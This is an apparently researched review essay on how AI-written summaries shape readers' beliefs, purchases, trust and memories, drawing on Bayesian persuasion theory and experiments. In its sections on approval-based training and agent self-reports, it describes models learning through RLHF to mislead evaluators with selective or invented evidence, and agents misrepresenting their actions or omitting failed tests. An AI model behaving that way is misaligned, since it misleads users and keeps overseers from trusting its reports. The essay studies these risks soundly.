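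Governments try to influence summaries too. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how six chatbots and four search engines handle false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. For example, after Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine, so the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that, across 30 questions, the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

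This result is encouraging about chatbots, though 30 questions is a small sample and NewsGuard already knew about the false stories. The questions tested outright falsehoods, which a model can check against other reports. A government that promoted only true stories that suited it would be much harder to detect.

### Training that rewards approval

Training on people's preferences rewards the summaries that people approve of, which are not always the best ones. In a 2026 study by Chan and colleagues, 50 readers answered questions about the content of each medical summary and then rated it on nine qualities, including how informative and easy to understand it was. The ratings had almost no correlation with the readers' scores on the questions (0.08 at most). A developer who trained a model on those ratings could raise the ratings without helping anyone understand the research.

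*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested how well people spot misleading summaries. The researchers asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, misleading flaw. Other people then looked for problems in them, with or without critiques written by a language model. They found the intended flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they also wrote summaries whose flaws were harder to find. People wrote the misleading summaries, so the experiment shows that such summaries can get past an evaluator, but not that a model would learn to write them.

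In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that models could learn to mislead people without being told to. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on human preferences. The researchers used it to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs, then gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether each result was correct. After the training, the models convinced people more often but were no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs.

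On questions about passages, the models had learned to defend wrong answers by selecting only the evidence that fitted, inventing evidence, or making consistent but untrue arguments. Selective evidence is the hardest of these to catch in a few minutes, because the evaluator has to read the whole passage to see what is missing. The models were small by today's standards and the time limit was tight, so we can infer little about current products from the size of the effect. The incentive behind it remains, because evaluators still have limited time and the texts have become longer.

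A model can write a misleading summary without having learned to deceive. The models in Zyskind's study could identify most of their own overstatements. This is consistent with a model having learned to write what people like, but also with it checking more carefully when asked to.

### Agents that report on their own work

After an AI agent carries out a task with many steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program, it tells the user what it did. This report is also a summary, drawn from a record of actions that may run to thousands of lines, and the agent writing it is the one whose work is under review. If evaluators judge the work mainly from the report, training will reward reports that make the work sound successful.

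OpenAI measured one form of this in its *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025. It used another model to compare the responses of ChatGPT's models with their written reasoning and actions, in conversations representative of ordinary use. The check flagged 4.8% of responses from the older model, o3, and 2.1% from GPT-5 with reasoning turned on, as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or actions. In a set of coding tasks designed to elicit such misrepresentations, the rate was about 47% for o3 and 17% for GPT-5.

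The fall shows that developers can reduce the problem by training against it. But 2.1% is not negligible for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and both models now have several successors. The check can also miss cases, because it relies on the written reasoning as evidence of what information the model had. If a model ignored a failed test and never mentioned it in its reasoning, the check might find no contradiction between the reasoning and the final report.

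Omission may be a more serious risk in these reports than false statements. Suppose an agent runs six tests on a repaired program and three fail. If it reports that all six passed, anyone who runs them again will find out. If it reports only the three that passed, every sentence is true, and the user may release the program without knowing that the other tests exist.

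## What can be inferred from evidence someone else has selected

When an agent reports that three tests passed, how much the user learns about the repaired program depends on how the agent chose which tests to report. If it picked three at random, three passes are fairly good evidence that the program works. If it looked for passes and left out failures, they show little more than that the program isn't completely broken. What a reader can infer from any summary likewise depends on how its evidence was selected.

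### Three favourable reports out of ten

Suppose a councillor wants to know whether a 20 mph limit works, and ten reports from other councils are on file. Each report has a 60% chance of being favourable if the limit works and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Before reading anything, she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. An AI system then gives her a summary that describes three of the reports, all favourable.

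Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, tells her how far to move:

odds after the summary = odds before × (chance of this summary if the limit works ÷ chance of this summary if it doesn't)

Her starting odds are 1 to 1. If she assumes that the system picked three reports at random, the calculation is:

0.6³ ÷ 0.4³ = 0.216 ÷ 0.064 = 3.375

Odds of 3.375 to 1 are a probability of 77%, so she becomes fairly confident that the limit works.

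Now suppose she learns the system's rule. It describes three favourable reports whenever the file has at least three, and otherwise three unfavourable ones. A file of ten will have at least three favourable reports 98.8% of the time if the limit works and 83.3% of the time if it doesn't:

0.988 ÷ 0.833 ≈ 1.19

That takes her only to 54%. If she then opens the file and finds five reports for the limit and five against, she returns to 50%, because each favourable report multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5.

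All three reports are genuine, and the councillor who reaches 77% has done her sums correctly. Her mistake is using the probability that three reports would be favourable instead of the probability that the system would show her three favourable reports. Even if the limit doesn't work, she would see this summary five times out of six.

Knowing the rule saves her from overconfidence, but it doesn't bring back the missing evidence. If she has to guess whether the limit works, her chance of being right depends on what she has seen:

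| Evidence | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Three reports chosen by the rule | 58% |
| Three reports chosen at random | 65% |
| All ten reports | 73% |

### When a summary loses nothing

A much shorter summary would have served her better. "Six of the ten reports are favourable" describes no report at all, yet it tells her everything in the file that bears on her question. Only the difference between the two counts affects the odds:

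change in odds = 1.5^(favourable reports − unfavourable reports)

Any two files with six favourable reports therefore change her belief in the same way, whatever she thought beforehand. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls two such pieces of evidence "equivalent". A summary that gives the same result only for equivalent files is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it loses nothing relevant to the question. Milgrom also proved that a single number can be sufficient whenever any two possible pieces of evidence are either equivalent or one is more favourable than the other, whatever the reader's prior belief.

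The summary with three favourable reports is far from sufficient. It would look the same whether the file contained three favourable reports, which should lower the councillor's estimate to 16%, or ten, which should raise it to 98%.

A summary that is sufficient for one question may be useless for another. Suppose the limit might work in towns but not villages, or the reverse, and the file contains five favourable reports from towns and five unfavourable ones from villages. A councillor who reads the file should be 88% confident that the limit works in towns and 12% confident that it works in villages. One who reads only that five of the ten reports are favourable has to stay at 50% for both. The count would also be insufficient if some reports were much better than others, or if several reused the same data, because the calculation assumes that all ten are independent and of equal quality.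 A lossless summary is therefore hard to write without knowing what the reader will use it for.

Even the best summary can't contain more information about the question than its source. The proof is short. Anyone who has the file and knows the rule can produce the summary, then ignore everything else. Whatever a reader could decide from the summary, someone with the file could decide too, so access to the file can never put a person at a disadvantage. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality:

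I(question; summary) ≤ I(question; source)

Here I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The two sides are equal when the summary is sufficient.

The inequality assumes that the summary draws only on the source, but a language model can also draw on its training. It also covers only what a text contains, so a busy councillor may still learn more from a good page than from 200 pages she can't finish.

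### How sceptical readers can force disclosure

So far the councillor has been told the rule, but sometimes she can work out what is missing by considering that someone chose not to show it.

Milgrom considers a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer purchases. The salesman can hide data or describe it vaguely but can't lie about it, perhaps because the buyer could check or because advertising laws forbid lying. Milgrom argues that showing the good results and withholding the bad ones fails against a buyer who knows that something is missing. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument in the same year.

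Suppose a campaign group that wants the speed limit holds the ten reports, and the councillor knows there are ten. If all ten were favourable, the group would show them all, so when it shows only nine, she can conclude that the tenth is unfavourable. A group with nine favourable reports therefore has to show all nine, because showing only eight would make it look as if it had no more than eight. The same reasoning applies to a group with eight favourable reports, or seven, and so on. The councillor therefore treats every hidden report as unfavourable, and the group's best response is to show every favourable report it has. She can then work out exactly what is in the file.

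This councillor infers from a summary with three favourable reports that there are also seven unfavourable ones, which lowers her estimate to 16%. She can infer this because a group with five favourable reports would have hurt its own case by showing only three.

Milgrom states two conditions for this result: communication costs nothing, and the reader can detect that information has been withheld. Others are built into the set-up. The reader can trust whatever the sender shows, and knows which way the sender wants to sway her. She must also be as sceptical as the theory requires, and the sender must expect her to be.

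### How a sender can persuade a reader who knows the rule

Scepticism protects people less when the sender controls what evidence is produced. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Thirty of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which questions to ask witnesses, but must report the full results.

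With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, the judge convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and also does so for three in seven of the innocent:

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

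When the result points to guilt, the defendant has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts. The judge convicts 60 defendants, half of them innocent, despite knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge has not been fooled, and their average belief in guilt across all 100 cases is still 30%, as it must be for anyone who follows Bayes' rule. The prosecutor gains by making each favourable result just strong enough to change the decision. The judge does no better than by acquitting everyone, which would also have given the right verdict in 70 of the 100 cases.

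The main difference from Milgrom's salesman is that the prosecutor can commit to a method before seeing the result. The salesman looks at the evidence before deciding what to reveal, so the buyer can learn something from each omission. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that choosing a method can also mean choosing how much to blur information that is already available, as a school does when it reports broad grades instead of exact marks. A rule for turning files into summaries also determines how much of the available information is blurred.

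The councillor's summary can work in this way. Suppose she will keep the limit only if she reaches a certain level of confidence. Before anyone knows what the reports contain, the chance that she will keep it is:

| Confidence she needs | Reads the whole file | Reads the summary and knows the rule | Reads the summary and assumes a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 40% | 91% | 91% |
| 70% | 22% | 0% | 91% |

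If 52% is enough for her, the rule more than doubles the chance that she keeps the limit, even though she understands the rule perfectly. If she needs 70%, knowing the rule protects her, and a campaigner would have to choose a stricter one, such as having the summary favour the limit only when at least six reports did. She would then reach 79% on seeing a favourable summary, and would keep the limit 40% of the time, still nearly twice as often as if she had read the file. But the original rule is far more effective with someone who takes the three reports as a random sample.

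### What readers of AI summaries don't know

Readers of AI summaries are usually in a weaker position than the buyer or the judge, because they often can't tell what evidence the system had to work with. Three favourable reports might be all that a search found, or three out of fifty. If there were only three, seeing them all is as good as seeing a random sample, and a reader who assumed that unfavourable reports had been left out would be penalizing the system for omitting evidence that never existed.

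Brevity also makes omissions harder to interpret. In Milgrom's argument, an omission looks suspicious because whoever left the information out could easily have included it, but a short summary may omit something only because there was no room.

The reader also doesn't know the rule, or whether there is an aim behind the selection. A buyer knows that the salesman wants a sale, but the councillor doesn't know whether the model's habits favour the speed limit, oppose it or have nothing to do with it. This matters a great deal, because the same three favourable reports support different conclusions:

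| How the system chose three reports out of ten | Belief that the limit works |
|---|---|
| Favourable ones if it could find three | 54% |
| At random | 77% |
| Unfavourable ones if it could find three | 93% |
| Equal chance of the first or second rule | 57% |
| Equal chance of any of the three | 60% |

The value in the third row is high because praise is strong evidence when it comes from a system that looks for criticism. Such a system would have shown some criticism if the file had contained enough.

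In the fourth row, the councillor ends up much closer to 54% than to 77% because a summary with three favourable reports is itself a sign of selection. The first rule produces such a summary 91% of the time, and a random choice does so only 14% of the time, so after reading it she should be 87% sure that the system followed the first rule. Even if she had initially thought there was only a 10% chance of that rule, her estimate after reading the summary should be 68%, well short of 77%.

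Economists have studied this kind of uncertainty with human senders. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a firm that reads a central bank's report before deciding how much to invest. The firm can't tell whether the report follows the bank's official method or contains whatever a political leader wanted. The reader of an AI summary faces even more uncertainty, because there may be no official method to compare the summary with.

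The disclosure argument also assumes that a salesman reveals more because buyers' suspicion costs him money. A model writing a summary doesn't lose a sale when a reader is suspicious, so the pressure to disclose has to come through the developer, who would respond only if users noticed omissions and complained or left. Readers who can't see omissions are unlikely to do so.

Research on what models tend to omit can supply some of the missing knowledge. When a summary doesn't mention a subject, that is stronger evidence that the source didn't cover it if the system usually mentions that subject when it is present. In the set of medical abstracts described earlier, about a quarter dealt with adverse effects. Suppose a summarizer mentions these nine times out of ten when they are in the abstract. If a summary doesn't mention any, the chance that the abstract dealt with them falls from 25% to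 about 3%. If the summarizer mentions them only half the time, the chance is still 14%. A reader who knows neither how often abstracts deal with adverse effects nor how often the summarizer mentions them can't tell how reassuring the omission is.

### What people do with one-sided evidence

In experiments, many people fail to make these inferences even when they know that the evidence is selected and have what they need to correct for it. Researchers call this mistake selection neglect.

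Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students short accounts of six legal disputes. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore chain for false arrest after a manager had him handcuffed for insisting on talking to staff on the shop floor. Some students read only the background, some read the background and one side's arguments, and some read both sides' arguments. All then estimated how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides would favour the plaintiff.

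The researchers made it easy for students to allow for the missing side. They repeatedly told them that the jurors had read more than the students had, and the arguments added no facts to the background material. But students who saw only the plaintiff's case predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, compared with 9.5 among those who saw only the defendant's case and 11.3 among those who saw both. The effect was largest when both sides had strong cases.

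Students who had seen one side were also slightly more confident. Asked for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number, they gave one 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for those who had seen both sides. They were no more accurate, and those who saw only the plaintiff's case were less accurate. Brenner and colleagues suggest that confidence depends on how consistent the evidence is. If so, a summary that leaves out contrary evidence could make readers more confident without making them more accurate, because the remaining evidence is more consistent.

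In a later experiment, 203 students watched actors deliver the arguments on video, for nearly four minutes a side. The gap between the two one-sided groups grew to almost five votes. A final experiment with 149 students tested a remedy. Half of them first had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap was 2.7 votes in this group and 7.1 in the other. The students who were asked expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker on average, so the bias seems to come mainly from not thinking about the other side, and much less from a low opinion of it.

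In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) used numbers instead of legal arguments, so that there was an exact right answer. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned more the closer their estimate was to the average of the six. Each person saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, and added others only if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

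In one task, someone who had guessed "above" would see four numbers with an average of 130. The two hidden ones had to be 50, 70 or 90, so the best estimate for each was 70:

(4 × 130 + 2 × 70) ÷ 6 = 110

A comparison group of 38 people saw a 70 on the screen in place of each hidden number, and their answers averaged 109.8. The answers of the 74 people who had to remember the hidden numbers for themselves averaged 119.4, about halfway between the correct answer and the average of the visible numbers.

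Enke scored each answer from 0 for a full correction to 1 for ignoring the hidden numbers. About half the participants answered consistently enough to classify, and 87% of these either corrected fully or didn't correct at all. So an average score of about one half doesn't mean that most people make half the necessary correction. If the councillors reading a selective summary divided the same way, some would be near 54% and others near 77%.

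Several variations of the experiment suggest that people didn't think of the hidden numbers. Nearly 80% could work out the average of a set of numbers above or below 100 when asked directly, so most were able to do the arithmetic. When the computer chose the visible numbers at random, participants no longer needed to correct for selection, but many still averaged only the numbers they could see. People also neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were awkward to add up. This is a reason for some caution about long, dense summaries, which may leave readers less attention for what is missing.

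A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the average neglect score from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. People who first completed six similar tasks, and learned the right answer after each round, did no better than those who hadn't.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory that withholding unfavourable information should fail because people should assume the worst about anything withheld. In the experiment, one participant, the sender, held private information, and another, the receiver, decided how to act on what the sender revealed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and those who expected less scepticism withheld more.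 *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong selection neglect, in an investment game where people could learn from the outcomes of others' investments.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism among receivers who had not had repeated feedback. Enke's result suggests that a little feedback may not be enough to correct it, but the two experiments differ in many other ways. A councillor who never compares a summary with its file gets no feedback, so she has little chance to learn how much the summaries omit.

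## How summaries change what readers believe, choose and remember

The experiments on selection neglect used legal arguments and numbers. Other researchers have tested AI summaries directly, measuring what people thought, trusted, remembered, learned or would buy after reading one. Most of these experiments used summaries that the researchers had deliberately slanted or altered, so they show what a distorted summary can do but provide little evidence of how often summaries are distorted.

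### Opinions after a one-sided overview

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results on one of four disputed health topics: raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. A control group saw only these results. Everyone else also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote the summaries, with instructions to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms.

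The summaries drew only on the headlines and snippets already on the page, so they added no evidence. Someone who read and weighed all twelve results would have had no reason to reach a different view because of the summary. But attitudes moved towards the summary's side by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, whichever side that was. The table gives the shifts in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary:

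| Compared with no summary | Benefits only | Harms only |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to use it | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Views on policy | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. That is modest for one person reading one summary, but the people who read about benefits ended up about half a standard deviation away from those who read about harms, even though both groups had the same twelve results.

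Only the summaries about harms reliably changed what people intended to do or what policy they supported. The difference between the two kinds of summary was not statistically significant, however, so this doesn't establish that warnings are more persuasive than praise. A summary's position had a smaller effect. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, mainly when they described harms, but position made no significant difference to intentions or policy views.

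Participants couldn't click on the results, hadn't chosen the topic, and answered questions immediately after viewing the page. Half finished the study in under five minutes. People who care about the answer to their search may read more carefully, or they may stop at the summary and never reach the opposing results.

The study by Xu, Dash and colleagues also can't show what happens when nobody tells the model to take a side. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, using two American events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the Third World Liberation Front student protests of 1968. Participants read either a Wikipedia text or a GPT-4o summary, and some of the summaries were generated without political instructions. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell reports that even accurate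 summaries of this kind influenced people's opinions, and calls the effects "modest". Wikipedia also emphasizes some facts over others, so a difference between the two groups doesn't show which text was slanted.

A summary can also change what readers think other people believe. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries of social media discussions led people to see polarized threads as balanced. When the summaries gave the percentage of commenters who agreed, people conformed more to the majority. A councillor who reads a summary of residents' letters could miss how divided the residents are, and adding percentages could make her more likely to defer to the majority.

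### What people would buy

News reports about AI summaries most often cite a figure from the purchase experiment by Alessa and colleagues. In the experiment, 70 people read either original customer reviews or AI summaries of them, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that those who read positive summaries said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the original reviews.

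The university describes this as customers being "32% more likely" to buy. The gap is actually about 31 percentage points, and in relative terms the summaries raised willingness to buy by 60%:

83.7 ÷ 52.3 ≈ 1.60

Neither number applies to ordinary summaries, because the researchers chose examples in which the summary had drastically changed the tone of the review, for instance from negative to positive. This is a reasonable way to find out whether changes of tone matter to shoppers at all. But such reversals were rare in the researchers' own measurements. Suppose that two summaries in every hundred turn an unfavourable review into a favourable one, each has the full effect seen in the experiment, and the other 98 change nothing. Average willingness to buy would then rise by only about 0.6 percentage points:

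0.02 × 31.4 ≈ 0.6

The true average could even be negative. In the first set of models that Alessa and colleagues tested, the most common change was a positive product review becoming a neutral summary, which would presumably make people less keen to buy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a badly distorted summary can change a choice, but no evidence that AI summaries increase sales overall. It also had only 70 participants, and they spent no money.

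Wang and colleagues compared the influence of a summary with that of the reviews themselves in a larger experiment. They showed 278 people Amazon's descriptions of a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some bin bags, and asked how they felt about each product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. Half the participants then saw an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. Everyone answered the same questions again after each new piece of information, so the researchers could measure how much each one changed their answers.

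The positive and negative summaries covered the same features. Wang and colleagues took Amazon's real summary and reversed its judgements, so that "fast" autofocus became "slow". On average, the summaries moved people's attitudes 0.64 points in the expected direction on a five-point scale. That average hides large differences. The researchers' statistical model implies the following shifts for someone with a typical starting opinion:

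| | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summary before the reviews | 0.30 | 1.48 |
| Summary after the reviews | 0.16 | 0.62 |

A negative summary shown first moved people by almost a point and a half, nearly ten times as far as a positive one shown last. Part of the gap between positive and negative summaries may come from the scale, because people who already like a product from the seller's description can't move up much. In the search experiment, where people started without a sales pitch, benefits and harms moved attitudes about equally.

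The reviews were just as influential whether people read them first or second. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people's ratings moved about 0.7 points further towards the reviews than towards the summary. When they agreed, the difference was not significant. In roughly half of all cases, the summary didn't change a person's rating.

Reading four reviews was enough to undo much of the effect of a bad summary, which is fairly encouraging for people who read both. But Amazon and Google put the summary first, where it has the most influence, and shoppers who stop there never see the reviews that might correct it. The summaries in this experiment were entirely positive or entirely negative. Real ones tend to be more measured, so their effect is probably smaller.

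Participants also seemed to underestimate the summaries. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, although it had moved them more in about 28%. The opposite mistake, crediting the summary when the reviews had moved them more, occurred in about 5% of cases. Being helpful isn't quite the same as being influential, and someone might sensibly call a source unhelpful after it had misled them. Still, one participant said "I listen to people over AI", and shoppers who say this may be influenced by AI more than they think.

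### Trust in rewritten news

When AI summaries calm the tone of a news story, they may also affect how much people trust it. *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of tone on about 180 Americans, using full articles that language models had rewritten. Each person read one of four versions of a political story, with either a neutral or an extreme tone and either balanced or one-sided framing. Another 45 people read the original article.

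The versions with an extreme tone provoked more negative emotions, and readers trusted them less. The effects of framing were less straightforward. Balanced articles written in an extreme tone surprised readers and seemed more biased to them. The researchers connect this to the hostile media effect, the tendency of people with strong views to see balanced coverage as biased against their side.

If this applies to summaries, readers may trust a calm summary more than the angry article behind it, even if the calm wording has removed something important. But the experiment is weak evidence for this, because each version had only about 45 readers and the paper is inconsistent about the result. Its abstract emphasizes the harm done by extreme tone, while its introduction describes the effects of tone as minimal and those of framing as more substantial.

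Telling readers that a language model had changed the article modestly increased their trust in it. Readers were also shown the original article with the disclosure, so some of the extra trust may have come from being able to compare the two versions, and a label alone might not have the same effect.

### Memory of an accident

People who read a recap of a meeting they attended, or police officers who read an AI-written account of an incident they saw, might notice an error because they remember the event, whereas someone reading a summary of an unfamiliar report has nothing to compare it with. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) examined whether such memories protect readers from errors.

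SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a study in which researchers first tested how well AI systems summarize video. They used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. The clips were almost identical, except that one had a stop sign at the junction and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarized each clip five times, with instructions to be factual and to write at least 300 words.

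Each of the 20 summaries contained between seven and 21 mistakes. On average, they left out 51.6% of the central details, and 60% added things that weren't in the clip, such as extra pedestrians or vehicles. Nineteen of the 20 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. One stated that the pedestrian never entered the road.

The models may not have detected the collision, since AI systems often process video as a series of still images and can miss a brief event between them. Lack of space can't explain the omission, because 300 words is ample for a 25-second clip. Failing to detect a collision would be a different problem from reading about one and judging it unimportant, so the result is weak evidence about summaries of text. Two clips and one prompt are also too few to estimate a general error rate for video, and Flash-Lite is one of Google's cheaper models.

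In the second part, 331 people watched one of the clips, and 328 of them passed the attention checks. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and took a 12-question test. One question asked whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Of those whose summary named the correct sign, 83.6% answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong one. The second figure is below the 50% expected from guessing. People still remembered some of the scene, since 96.6% of them correctly recalled whether it took place in the day or at night.

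The researchers had themselves put the wrong sign into the summaries by combining passages from different AI outputs, so the experiment tested one plausible false detail. It didn't test the models' most common and most serious error, which was leaving out the collision. Someone who had watched the clip would probably notice that omission, but a reader who had only the summary couldn't.

It is also unclear how far the summaries changed people's memories. Some viewers may never have noticed the sign, or may have forgotten it by the next day, and simply trusted the summary. Psychologists raised this objection decades ago, when McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) criticized earlier experiments of the same kind. A simple model shows how much of the result it could explain. Suppose that some viewers remember the sign whatever they read, some answer as the summary does, and the rest guess, with half of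 the guesses being right:

correct after an accurate summary = remember + follow + ½ guess = 83.6%

correct after a misleading summary = remember + ½ guess = 44.8%

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 38.8% who follow the summary. Since the three groups add up to 100%, about 33% guess and 28% remember. These shares reproduce the results exactly, even if no viewer lost a true memory. They don't prove that this is what happened, and some people may well have replaced one sign with the other in their minds. But the gap between 83.6% and 44.8% combines the help from an accurate summary with the harm from a misleading one, so it shouldn't be read as the share of memories that AI erased.

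By this estimate, about four viewers in ten gave whichever answer the summary contained. The distinction may matter less in a courtroom than it does to a psychologist. If a witness reads an AI summary before testifying and then agrees with it, the testimony may look like independent support for the summary when the witness is only repeating it.

Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that participants accepted the false detail at the same rate whether they were told that an AI or a person had written the summary. This fits research that found the effect well before AI summaries existed. In experiments by Loftus, Miller and Burns in 1978, 1,242 people saw slides of a car hitting a pedestrian and then received correct or misleading information about a stop or yield sign. The misleading information distorted memory more when people received it just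 before the memory test than straight after the slides. Sim and colleagues gave people the summary just before the test, so their result may be near the largest effect a single false detail can have.

Another experiment found a much weaker effect. *Slip Through the Chat* had 180 people read three articles, about a shoplifting case, the funding of drug development and politics in Thailand. Some then read an AI summary or discussed the article with a chatbot, either of which could include false information. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* reports that people who read misleading summaries had slightly more false memories than those who read honest ones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The misleading chatbot had a clear effect, making false memories 2.92 times as likely as in the group that read only the articles.

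The experiment's five groups averaged only 36 people each, so it could have missed a moderate effect of summaries. The two results are compatible if a false detail misleads people most when it concerns something they barely noticed, such as a road sign. The results also suggest that asking a chatbot follow-up questions about a doubtful summary is risky, because a chatbot that repeats the error may make people more likely to remember it as true.

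### What readers learn

Summaries can also help people, and the best evidence concerns memory for facts. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared AI-written and human-written accounts of historical events. In their first experiment, 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike in either a ChatGPT summary or a text adapted from an expert blog post, then answered factual questions. In the second, 1,912 people read about the strike and the Third World Liberation Front, either in GPT-4o summaries or in edited Wikipedia articles of about the same length. The second experiment appears to be the same one in which Shu and colleagues found an effect on opinions.

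People who read the AI summaries answered more questions correctly. The advantage was 0.48 standard deviations in both experiments, so a typical reader of the AI version did better than about 68% of those who read the human-written version. The advantage held across levels of income, education and digital literacy. The AI texts had shorter sentences and scored as easier to read, which is a likely reason.

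The researchers also had GPT-4o write deliberately liberal and conservative versions, and readers of both still remembered more than readers of Wikipedia. People can therefore learn facts effectively from a slanted summary, so remembering a summary well does not mean it was balanced.

The questions in the second experiment covered only facts that appeared in every version. They fairly tested how clearly each text presented those facts, but not what the AI summary had left out. If the councillor took a similar test on her three-sentence summary, she might score full marks on the fall in collisions, but she wouldn't be tested on the similar streets. The first experiment was even more favourable to ChatGPT, because the researchers had given it the questions and answers and told it to include them.

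Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search*, measured something closer to understanding, and their results were less favourable to AI. In seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants, people learned about a practical subject, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, from either a language model's answers or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who had used a language model felt they had learned less and put less effort into the advice. Their advice was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more like other people's. Readers who didn't know how the writers had researched the subject were less likely to follow the advice of those who had used a language model.

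People who read an AI summary felt they had learned less than people who read websites, even when both groups had the same core facts. Adding web links to the AI answer didn't remove this feeling. Melumad and Yun attribute the difference to effort. Someone who reads several websites has to compare them, decide what matters and combine it into their own account. People who read a summary skip this work, so they remember less of the reasoning that connects the facts.

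Both sets of results can be right. Karell and colleagues gave people finished texts of similar length, so no one had to search or combine sources, and then asked for specific facts. Melumad and Yun had people do their own research and then write advice. A clear summary may be the better way to learn when a strike took place but may prepare people less well than several sources to explain why it failed. However, the advice task doesn't measure whether people would judge better, because short, generic advice about gardening may still be right.

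The experiments also compare summary readers with people who read something else, although many busy readers would otherwise read nothing. Xu, Dash and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who read summaries remembered more than those who read full texts, and were better at applying what they had learned to related subjects. None of the experiments described here tested whether an accurate, representative summary leads to better decisions than no summary, perhaps the most important comparison for everyday use.

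### Who is more affected, and for how long

The evidence is mixed on whether people who trust AI more are more likely to be misled. In the search experiment, people with more general trust in AI shifted their attitudes and intentions further towards summaries of benefits. They also shifted their intentions and policy views, but not their attitudes, further towards summaries of harms. In the accident experiment, neither trust in AI nor familiarity with it affected how often people accepted the false sign.

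The difference may come from the tasks. People forming an opinion about fluoride can discount a source they don't trust, but people trying to recall a road sign may not realize that their answer came from the summary, so they wouldn't discount it even if they distrusted the summary. This explanation is speculative, and the smaller study could also have missed a weak effect of trust.

Summaries of benefits had a stronger effect on the attitudes and intentions of participants who were less familiar with the topic. Familiarity didn't significantly change the effect of summaries of harms. Participants rated their own familiarity and trust after seeing the page, so the page could have affected the ratings. For example, reading a confident summary about raw milk may make someone feel more familiar with it.

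*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reports an earlier experiment on witnesses. People who knew less about chatbots but more about AI in general were more likely to form false memories, as were people more interested in crime investigations. These results were exploratory, and there is no clear reason why the two kinds of familiarity should have opposite effects.

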